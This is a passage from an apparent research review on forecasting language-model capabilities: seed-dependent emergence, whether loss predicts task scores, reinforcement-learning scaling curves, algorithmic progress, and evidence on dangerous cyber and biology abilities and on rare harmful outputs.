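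The MMLU result is less impressive than it looks. Random guessing scores 25 per cent, so the two groups differ mainly in whether the model answers in the required format. The seeds also share almost all of their pretrained weights. The larger model trained for five passes over the data instead of two, which may explain part of its advantage.

The split does not depend on exact-match scoring. For addition, the runs still formed two groups when Zhao and colleagues took the highest token loss in each answer and averaged it over the test set. The loss on MMLU answers also clustered, and a statistical test rejected a single peak ($p<0.001$). The loss on the training text, by contrast, formed one smooth peak across the 80 seeds. On the counting task, however, the failed runs were more spread out in loss than in accuracy.

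### An example with ten seeds

Suppose a failed run scores 5 per cent and a successful one 90 per cent, and that with each doubling of model size, two more of ten seeds succeed.

| Relative size | Successful seeds | Mean score | Median score | One run per size, first lab | One run per size, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 10 | 22% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 4 of 10 | 39% | 5% | 5% | 90% |
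| 4 | 6 of 10 | 56% | 90% | 5% | 90% |
| 8 | 8 of 10 | 73% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The mean rises by 17 points at every step, while the median jumps from 5 to 90 per cent when successes become the majority. Each lab also sees a jump, but at a different model size, and both would be wrong to treat that size as the threshold. With these odds, a lab training one model per size has a 39 per cent chance of seeing a model fail after a smaller one has succeeded.

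A finer metric would not smooth out either lab's curve, since no run scores between 5 and 90. More seeds would.

### What changes inside the model

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, from June 2026, investigated the cause of such differences in Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. The tasks were copying a string, completing a repeated word, continuing a numbered list, and identifying which of two people in a sentence receives something. A model counted as having an ability once it gave the correct next token the highest probability.

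On the copying task, all ten seeds succeeded at 160 and 410 million parameters, but some smaller models never did. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, though the timing varied widely between models of the same size trained from different seeds. Within a run, the jump in the right token's probability mentioned in the previous section happened between consecutive checkpoints, typically 1,000 steps apart.

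The researchers then compared the checkpoints just before and after the jump. They ran the same prompt through both and made individual attention heads in the earlier model use their attention patterns from the later one. Changing the 16 heads with the largest individual effects recovered most of the later model's performance. For copying, these included a head that attended to the previous token and one that attended to the text to be copied. Before the jump, both had spread their attention almost evenly.

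This is good evidence that the earlier model mainly lacked the ability to attend to the right places. But it applies to single prompts, and the researchers chose the heads by their effect on those same prompts. Other prompts for the same task could become solvable at different times. In the 410-million-parameter models, the important heads for two copying prompts overlapped by 23 per cent on average, compared with 5 per cent expected by chance. The experiment also doesn't explain why a model learns the pattern earlier with one seed than with another.

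Synthetic tasks allowed a stronger intervention because the researchers knew the right attention pattern in advance. In one task, every output bit was the parity of a few input bits, much like the problem Barak and colleagues studied. The loss fell in steps, and in the step the researchers examined, two attention heads began to focus on the inputs for one output bit. With 16 input bits and 8 of them in each parity, a transformer made almost no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers added a bonus to the attention scores of the right positions, it learned the task in under 1,000.

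In the other task, each cell in a row changed according to its neighbours. Longer rows lengthened the plateau, and with 512 cells it had not ended after 10,000 steps. With the bonus, the plateau lasted about 100 steps whatever the length of the row.

More attention heads generally helped on both tasks. The researchers suggest that each head learns independently, so a model with more heads is more likely to have one that finds a useful pattern early. This would explain why larger Pythia models learn sooner, but nobody has tested it by changing only the number of heads in a language model. Size doesn't always help, since a one-layer model solved the parity task while models with 8 or 12 layers failed.

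### Do these results apply to frontier models?

Companies train a frontier model once, at a scale far beyond any of these experiments, so nobody can compare ten training runs to see whether an ability was likely to appear or appeared by chance.

One reason to expect smooth progress is that a large model learns many skills. Suppose it has an even chance of learning each of 1,000 independent skills. The share it learns will almost always be between 47 and 53 per cent, even though each individual skill is unpredictable. The theory that derives scaling laws from skills with power-law frequencies relies on the same averaging.

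There is direct evidence of jumps hidden in this way. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) split the loss into parts for groups of similar examples and found frequent breakthroughs that were not visible in the total loss. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) ran experiments on how a language model learns syntax and likewise concluded that a smooth loss curve can hide many transitions.

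Averaging may also explain a result that seems to conflict with the Pythia study. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) found that on BIG-Bench tasks where scores jump suddenly as models get larger, scores rise smoothly over the training of a single model. If a model learns to answer different questions at different times, its score on the whole test will rise gradually.

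Benchmark averages are fairly stable across seeds too. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained most of the Pythia seeds, and their paper *PolyPythias* (2025) reports only two outliers among 50 runs. Both had 410 million parameters and spikes in their training loss. But the models agreed much less on individual questions, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

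The order in which models learn skills is also partly predictable. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked how models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters learned 91 simple tasks. The models learned copying early and multistep arithmetic late, and the rank correlation between two models' learning orders averaged 0.81. Agreement was substantially lower when they defined success relative to each model's best score instead of by a fixed accuracy.

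They could also predict the learning curve of a task they had left out, by comparing its function vector with those of other tasks. The predictions explained 68 to 84 per cent of the variance on average, depending on the model. The method can't yet forecast a new ability, because it extracts the vector from prompts the model already answers correctly.

Chance may matter less in larger models, but this is less clear. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of Pythia models that differed only in seed. Late in training, the larger models became more alike more quickly, while the smallest never did. On rare tokens, however, the models ended up less alike than before training. A frontier model will probably learn all the elementary skills in the Pythia study whatever its seed, but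 chance may still affect rarer or harder skills that it is only just able to learn.

Averaging also fails when skills depend on each other. If many tasks need the same attention pattern, a model may learn them all at about the same time. A company that wants to know whether its next model will have a particular ability also learns little from an average over a thousand others.

Larger experiments with several seeds are rare. Madaan and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-parameter models for *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) to measure how much scores vary by seed. As van der Wal and colleagues note, the models' checkpoints were not public in 2025, so other researchers could not use them to repeat the attention experiments. Ten runs could also easily miss an outcome that occurs in one run out of 50.

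### Verdict

The account passes the derivation test in simple cases, since the mathematics of parity learning and of sparse attention shows how steady progress can produce a long plateau and then a sudden drop in loss. It also does well on the intervention test, because changing the attention pattern shortens the plateau in synthetic tasks and makes an ability appear earlier in Pythia models.

The account's predictions are weaker. Theory gives the length of the plateau in the simplest models, but researchers have to fit the exponents for ordinary transformers, and nobody can tell from the random seed when a run will succeed. The account holds in real language models with fewer than a billion parameters, but only for elementary tasks. Berti and colleagues note that researchers have not yet looked for a specific internal mechanism behind most of the 137 emergent abilities that Wei and colleagues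 catalogued.

It is settled that some jumps in ability occur in the model and not just in the score, and that they can occur at different model sizes or times in training depending on the random seed. Sparse attention is a partly settled explanation for the few abilities researchers have examined. Researchers don't yet know how much chance affects what a frontier model can do.

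## Predicting task scores from loss and compute

A company trains a frontier model only once, so it has to forecast the model's scores from smaller models. It usually uses a scaling law to predict the large model's loss from its compute, then a second curve to convert that loss into a score on a particular test. Both are fitted to small models.

### How a small error in loss becomes a large error in score

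On many tests the second curve is S-shaped. Models with a high loss do no better than guessing, models with a low loss get nearly everything right, and scores rise steeply in between. For a test with four options per question, such a curve might be

$$\text{score}=25\%+\frac{75\%}{1+e^{(L-L_0)/w}},$$

where $L$ is the loss, $L_0$ is the loss at which the score is halfway up, and $w$ sets how wide the rise is. With $L_0=1.90$ and $w=0.02$, the scores are as follows.

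| Loss | Score |
|---|---|
| 1.98 | 26% |
| 1.94 | 34% |
| 1.92 | 45% |
| 1.90 | 63% |
| 1.88 | 80% |
| 1.84 | 96% |

If a forecaster predicts a loss of 1.90 and is wrong by 0.02, or about 1 per cent, the score could be 45 or 80 per cent instead of 63. The same error at a loss of 1.98 would change the score by only about 2 points. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula from the section on scaling laws, lowering the loss by 0.02 at this level takes three to five times the compute, so even a very accurate loss forecast leaves a lot of uncertainty about the score.

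The forecaster also has to estimate the curve that relates loss to task score. If every small model has a loss of 1.98 or more, a curve with its midpoint at 1.86 fits about as well as one with its midpoint at 1.90. At a loss of 1.98, the two curves differ by about one percentage point, which is less than the sampling error of a test with 1,000 questions. But at a loss of 1.88, the first curve predicts a score of 45 per cent and the second predicts 80 per cent.

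### Does equal loss mean equal ability?

The method assumes that models with the same loss get the same score, however they reached that loss. Du and colleagues tested this in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They varied model size and the amount of data while keeping the training text, tokenisation and architecture fixed. Models with the same loss performed the same on a range of tasks. On some tasks, performance rose above chance only once the loss fell below a threshold, whatever the model's size.

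This makes loss a better guide than parameter count. The Chinchilla formula predicts the same loss for a 35-billion-parameter model trained on about 3.7 trillion tokens as for a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion. If the result holds at that scale, the two models should score above chance on the same tasks. The review *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a stronger result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that loss still predicts ability when the architecture or even the tokeniser changes, provided the pretraining data stay the same.

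The loss threshold for an ability is still hard to know in advance. Du and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict these abilities just by extrapolating the scores of models with higher losses. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress between companies. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test data, but similarly doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI's best internal model had reached 0.732 by November 2026, so the company could estimate when it would reach that range.

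### How often the forecast works

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, who had related a model's error rate $y$ to its loss by

$$y=\epsilon-k\,e^{-\gamma L},$$

with $\epsilon$, $k$ and $\gamma$ fitted for each task. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39 per cent. On the others it got worse with scale, changed direction, showed no trend, was too noisy to extrapolate, or rose suddenly.

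The 39 per cent figure is a strict count, because it treats a sudden S-shaped rise as irregular. Someone with models on both sides of the rise could fit a curve to it, but a forecaster usually has models on only one side. The tasks included standard tests such as BoolQ and HellaSwag.

Changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which models scored higher at equal loss. Gadre and colleagues had trained models on two web datasets, C4 and RedPajama. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models did better at equal loss on C4, but the C4 models did better at equal loss on code. On HellaSwag, which tests common sense, the two sets of models followed the same curve when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4, but separated when they measured it on code. The condition of fixed training data matters because a model trained on more code may predict code better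 without being any better at conversation. A single loss figure therefore can't rank models that learned from different data.

Details of the test set-up also mattered. Another study used ten of the same tasks and some of the same training data, but three of those tasks showed different trends there. Scores on CommonsenseQA changed direction in one study and rose cleanly in the other, and the two studies gave different numbers of answer options. The studies disagreed on BoolQ because one study's models covered too narrow a range of losses to show the trend.

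The re-analysis uses models from only two projects, and Lourie and colleagues accept that better measurement might make more tasks predictable. They also cite evidence that developers can choose a mixture of training data as well by comparing small models as by extrapolating from them.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Lourie and colleagues, citing a 2025 paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, note that multiple-choice scores are especially prone to sudden jumps. These scores are hard to predict because training loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the token that came next, while a multiple-choice score also depends on how much of the remaining probability goes to each wrong option.

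Suppose three models of increasing size answer the same question.

| Model | Probability of right option | Probability of best wrong option | Loss on right option | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2.30 | Correct |
| Medium | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.61 | Wrong |
| Large | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.92 | Correct |

The loss falls steadily with scale, but a model's answer to a multiple-choice question can go from correct to wrong and back. This can happen because a model that learns more about a subject also learns which wrong answers are plausible. A small model may give little probability to any of the options, while a better one concentrates probability on the right answer and the most plausible wrong one. Forecasting the score requires predicting how the probability of every wrong option on each question changes with scale, because averages don't show which option is most probable.

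Free-response questions avoid this particular problem, though exact-match scoring can still make their scores rise suddenly.

### Methods for seeing an ability early

The short-range forecasts in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* use further training on the task to get information from models that still score at chance. Fine-tuning lets a weaker model pass chance, and more fine-tuning data lets a still weaker one pass. Snell and colleagues measured how strong a model had to be to pass chance with different amounts of data, then extrapolated back to the few examples that fit in a prompt.

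For example, suppose models start to score above chance at a loss of 2.10 after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, at 2.05 after 1,000 and at 2.00 after 100. If the pattern continues, a model given ten examples should start to score above chance at a loss of about 1.95. The method provides a trend to extrapolate when scores are all at chance, but it needs a known task and training examples for it.

Ruan and colleagues took a different approach in 2024, using the published scores of existing models. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a few underlying factors can account for most of the differences between them. If $f_m$ is the list of factor values for model $m$, the forecast has the form

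$$f_m\approx u_k+v_k\log C_m,\qquad \text{score}_{m,j}\approx\sigma(a_j\cdot f_m+b_j).$$

$C_m$ is the model's training compute, $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function, and $a_j$ and $b_j$ describe task $j$. Each family of models $k$ has its own constants $u_k$ and $v_k$, because some families turn compute into ability more efficiently than others. The method needs no new training runs, and it can draw on far more models than one developer could afford to train. But it can only describe a new task in terms of factors that already separate existing models, so it can't predict when an ability will appear if that ability depends on something none of those models has learned.

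The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale in its capabilities index. This makes overall progress easier to follow but loses the detail needed to forecast an unusual skill.

### When training continues after pretraining

All of this applies to models that have only been pretrained. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. This can greatly improve the model's scores, but developers measure the pretraining loss before this step, so it stays the same.

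Figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 show the size of the effect. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report by 机器之心, is the source for the figures in the table. The last column is Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
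| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart on the index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. OpenAI's and Anthropic's losses are not comparable because, as Davidmanheim points out, Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token without making predictions better.

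Loss and capability have also improved at different rates over time. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all the progress in between must have come from later training. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capability index began to rise almost twice as fast during that period, at roughly the time reasoning models appeared. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, but 机器之心 reports that scores on the capability index did not accelerate as much.

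That comparison has some weaknesses. A unit on the index may not correspond to a fixed change in loss, OpenAI measured its losses on a small sample of its own code, and the change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o may have affected the curve. The table is stronger evidence because it includes models with equal losses and very different scores.

### Scaling curves for reinforcement learning

Developers therefore need a separate forecast for reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that a saturating curve fitted their results more stably than a power law. With $C$ as the compute spent on reinforcement learning, the pass rate follows

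$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$R_0$ is the starting pass rate and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how sharply the curve rises. A change in method can therefore raise the ceiling or let the model reach the same ceiling with less compute, and an early comparison of two methods may not show which.

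Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to results on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 attempts at each, and excluded roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, reports that the whole study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. It also reports that a larger model, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks, outperformed an 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement-learning compute. So both the ceiling and the speed depend on the pretrained model.

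Several developers report a simpler pattern, in which scores rise by a constant amount with each doubling of compute. Microsoft AI (2026) designed MAI-Thinking-1's training to produce such steady gains over thousands of steps, and Meta reported similar gains for Muse Spark. Both patterns can come from the same curve, measured over different ranges of compute. The next table uses a starting pass rate of 20 per cent, a ceiling of 80 per cent, $B=1$ and a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours.

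| GPU-hours | Saturating curve | Constant gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 40% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 20,000 | 60% | 60% |
| 40,000 | 68% | 70% |
| 80,000 | 73% | 80% |
| 160,000 | 76% | 90% |

A developer who stops at 20,000 GPU-hours cannot tell the curves apart. The constant gain must end somewhere, since no pass rate can exceed 100 per cent, but the early results don't show where.

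Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both formulas to the first 200 steps of training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, then checked the forecasts up to step 350, at almost twice the compute. Both formulas predicted scores well on mathematics and on the average of all the tests, but less well on coding and planning. A model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the constant gain, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. The tests covered tasks outside the training data, which makes them harder than those of Khatri and colleagues.

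Success in one domain did not reliably predict success in others. Training Qwen and Google's Gemma on the same mathematics problems changed their scores in opposite directions on many unrelated tasks. The training could also raise the share of problems a model solved on the first attempt while lowering the share it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. But on a planning puzzle that the Qwen model rarely solved before training, the first-attempt share rose from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and the 1,024-attempt share rose from 34 to 51 per cent.

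Cheng and colleagues also offer a theory of the curve's shape. In their model, an answer has two stages, choosing a strategy and carrying it out, and reinforcement learning mainly changes the choice. Let $u$ be the probability of choosing a strategy that works. With a single training problem, and with equal probabilities among the strategies that work and among those that don't, their equations reduce to

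$$\frac{du}{dt}=\kappa\,u^2(1-u)^2,$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant. Learning is slow when $u$ is small because few attempts earn a reward, and slow when $u$ is near 1 because little remains to correct. At $u=0.05$ or $0.95$ it is about 28 times slower than at $u=0.5$.

They prove that both formulas approximate this process with errors below 1 per cent over ranges of up to 30 percentage points of $u$. This explains why both fit so well and why a good fit is weak evidence about the ceiling. The proof assumes that the features the model uses to choose a strategy never change and that its skill at carrying out strategies has stopped improving. The constants still have to come from fitting.

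### Algorithmic progress moves the curves

A forecast made from today's small models assumes that the large model will use today's methods. If better methods arrive first, the same compute buys a lower loss. The simplest correction multiplies the compute by an efficiency gain $g$ for each of $t$ years:

$$C_{\text{effective}}=C\,g^t.$$

Ho and colleagues estimated a gain of about sixfold a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). Epoch AI describes the method as a statistical analysis that separates capability gains due to more compute from those due to better software.

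We can see how much this matters by starting with a model that has Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.973 and forecasting the score of a successor two years later with ten times the compute. We calculate scores with the S-shaped curve from the first example, which gives the original model 27 per cent.

| Assumed efficiency gain per year | Effective compute | Predicted loss | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|
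| None | 10 times | 1.922 | 44% |
| Threefold | 90 times | 1.889 | 73% |
| Sixfold | 360 times | 1.874 | 84% |

The assumption about methods matters more here than the tenfold increase in compute. A developer can reduce the problem by training new small models whenever its methods change. Outsiders have to guess at the methods, and they may get the compute wrong as well. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress. 机器之心 adds that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, which is less than outsiders had generally assumed.

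A single efficiency multiplier is also too simple. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of public methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better models 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. They compared the models by benchmark scores because loss on a fixed text would have been misleading when the training data differed.

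Their figure is much lower than sixfold, but it covers only pretraining with published methods, in runs of up to $10^{19}$ operations. Some improvements also help more at larger scales. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a change of architecture improves efficiency by 10 per cent in a small run and fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. Small experiments would underestimate such a gain. They could also overestimate the value of careful data filtering, which Patel and Han expect to matter less for large models.

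### Verdict

The link between loss and score is partly settled for models that share pretraining data and have had no reinforcement learning. It does well on the intervention test, because changing a model's size while keeping its loss fixed leaves its scores unchanged, and the link no longer holds when the data changes. But no one has derived the loss at which a task becomes possible. Forecasts succeed over short ranges and on a minority of tasks, at least in the largest re-analysis. Kaplan considers loss an excellent tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but published figures show that it can't be used to measure the finished model.

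The saturating curve for reinforcement learning is also partly settled. Theory now explains its shape in a simplified model, and the curve has predicted results at about twice the compute used to fit it. Its ceiling is much less certain, particularly for tasks unlike those in training. No comparable theory predicts the rate of algorithmic progress, so forecasters have to extrapolate from past years. Estimates of that rate depend heavily on the scale and kind of training they cover.

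## Which gaps matter most for forecasting dangerous capabilities

Even an accurate forecast of benchmark scores leaves out much of what people need to know about a dangerous model. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know which harmful abilities it will have, when they will appear, how reliably they will work, and how much warning the company will get from tests. How reliable an ability must be to be dangerous depends on the harm. If a model breaks into a computer system once in 100 attempts, an attacker who can run 1,000 attempts and check each one automatically will almost certainly succeed. The same success rate is of little use in a laboratory where each failed attempt takes weeks.

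For forecasting dangerous capabilities, the missing theoretical link between loss and particular abilities matters most, and the remaining puzzles of double descent and grokking matter least. This ranking is based on whether a gap concerns the way companies train frontier models, whether closing it would change a forecast, and whether forecasters can get the same information by measuring. Much of the evidence for the ranking comes from past forecasts.

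### Extrapolating time horizons

The best-known trend in AI forecasting comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

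$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{b}},$$

where $h$ is the horizon and $b$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. A long horizon doesn't guarantee reliability. With $b=1$ and a horizon of 27 hours, a model reaches 80 per cent success only on tasks shorter than 7 hours, and 99 per cent only on tasks shorter than about 16 minutes.

METR's original data, covering 2019 to 2025, showed the horizon doubling about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months and reports that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In a year, a 27-hour horizon would grow to about 90 hours at the older rate and about 270 at the newer one.

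The doubling time of METR's time horizons holds up well under reanalysis. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though at the current rate this would move forecast dates by only about four months. A more serious possibility is that METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time itself. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this. METR (2026) had also measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January 2026 task set, and estimated the rest.

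Equal steps on the time-horizon scale also may not represent equal improvements in capability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has even units. Scores can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much, so the same progress can look steady on one scale and accelerating on another.

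The trend also leaves out many kinds of work. Most of METR's tasks are software tasks, and the 27-hour figure covers only those with checkable answers. METR separately tested models on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

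Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated horizons with data on how AI companies use their own models, including figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons for real work also doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would put them about a year and a half behind the extrapolations. But Naam finds that from June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated ones, which would mean the delay is getting longer.

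In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra used the trend to predict that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. By March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, considered this much too low, because METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to Cotra's original forecast, though it comes from different tasks and so isn't a strict test. The trend may have been a better guide to the whole year than the surprising measurement two months into it.

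### A jump in hacking ability

A trend can be roughly right over several years and still give too little warning of a particular model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, because it considered the model's hacking ability dangerous. An attacker needs to be able to find a flaw in software and develop an exploit, a way of using the flaw to make the software do something unauthorised. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on both abilities.

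Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index of exploit development. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. People had trouble seeing the difference at first, partly because both models scored near the maximum on several older benchmarks, and partly because some evaluators had tested an early, weaker version of Mythos.

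It is less clear how much Mythos Preview improves the search for flaws in practice. Across 21 organisations, newly recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic was providing up to $100 million in credits for the search, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited software library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four that weren't real. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in finding flaws is mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious.

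The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* calls Mythos Preview a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. On one of the institute's simulated attacks, it succeeded in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. The ability may not be new, because a model that succeeds 10 per cent of the time has a 35 per cent chance of failing ten times in a row.

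Commentators disagree about whether Mythos Preview broke the trend. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, argues that it did not, given its larger size and the time that had passed, but that the renewed ability to build larger models was effectively a break. *5 Takes on Mythos* describes a dangerous threshold effect. Both can be right, because a model whose skill improves steadily can still reach a point where its attacks start to work against real systems. A forecaster who extrapolated by date would have been about seven months late, though one who knew that Anthropic was about to train a larger model might have done better.

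### From test scores to real harm

Exploit benchmarks test something fairly close to the harmful act, since an exploit either takes control of the test program or fails. In biology, a high score on a written test is much further from the ability to do harm.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that together model the steps of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters.

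Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. With so few successes, the trial could have missed a large effect, and the 95 per cent interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. There were some signs of a benefit. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. An unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

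By contrast, Scale AI reported that novices with AI did better than trained experts on several benchmarks of computer-based biology tasks. The results probably differ because laboratory work requires manual skill that text can't easily teach, and because participants in Hong's trial often failed to get accurate answers to specific questions. Both groups in that trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

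Someone forecasting harm from benchmark scores alone would therefore have overestimated how much these models helped novices. The trial is less reassuring about experts, who already have the manual skill and can recognise a wrong answer. Direct measurement is also slow. The laboratory work ended in August 2025 and the results appeared in February 2026, after developers had released stronger models.

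### Forecasting rare behaviours

A company can also miss a danger in a model it has already trained. It might test the model on a few thousand requests and then serve billions, so users could see behaviour too rare to have appeared in testing. Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic studied this problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025).

For each test request, they estimated the probability that the model would respond with the harmful behaviour. This probability can be far too small to find by sampling a few answers, but for a specific harmful text one can calculate it from the probabilities the model gives to each token. The more requests a model receives, the more dangerous the worst of them is likely to be. The mathematics of extreme values suggests that the highest probability among $n$ requests, $p_{\max}$, should approximately follow

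$$-\ln p_{\max}(n)= c\,n^{-k},$$

with $c$ and $k$ fitted to the most dangerous requests in the test. Suppose the worst of 100 requests produces the behaviour once in 163,000 attempts, and the worst of 1,000 requests produces it once in 8,100. Then $-\ln p_{\max}$ falls from 12 to 9, a drop of a quarter. If it drops by another quarter with each tenfold increase in requests, the worst of 100,000 requests will produce the behaviour about once in 160 attempts.

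The researchers forecast behaviour at up to 1,000 times the number of requests they had tested. In their tests on dangerous chemical and biological information, 86 per cent of forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is accurate enough to show whether a behaviour will remain negligible or become a regular problem.

The forecast assumes that later requests resemble the test requests, which may not be true when attackers search for weaknesses. It also requires the finished model, so it can't predict how the next model will behave. Within those limits, it works without any explanation of why the model misbehaves.

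### Are trends enough?

This success supports the view that forecasters don't need to understand mechanisms. Developers have planned training runs with scaling laws for years without knowing what sets the exponents, and METR's estimate of the doubling time changes little under many changes of method. Nobody has yet used a theory of what happens inside networks to predict when a dangerous ability will appear, so anyone who must make a decision this year has little choice but to extrapolate.

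The opposing view is that a trend lasts only as long as its causes do, so only someone who understands the causes can warn that it will end. An important recent case is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's own contribution to research is probably the main cause. Outsiders cannot check this explanation because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

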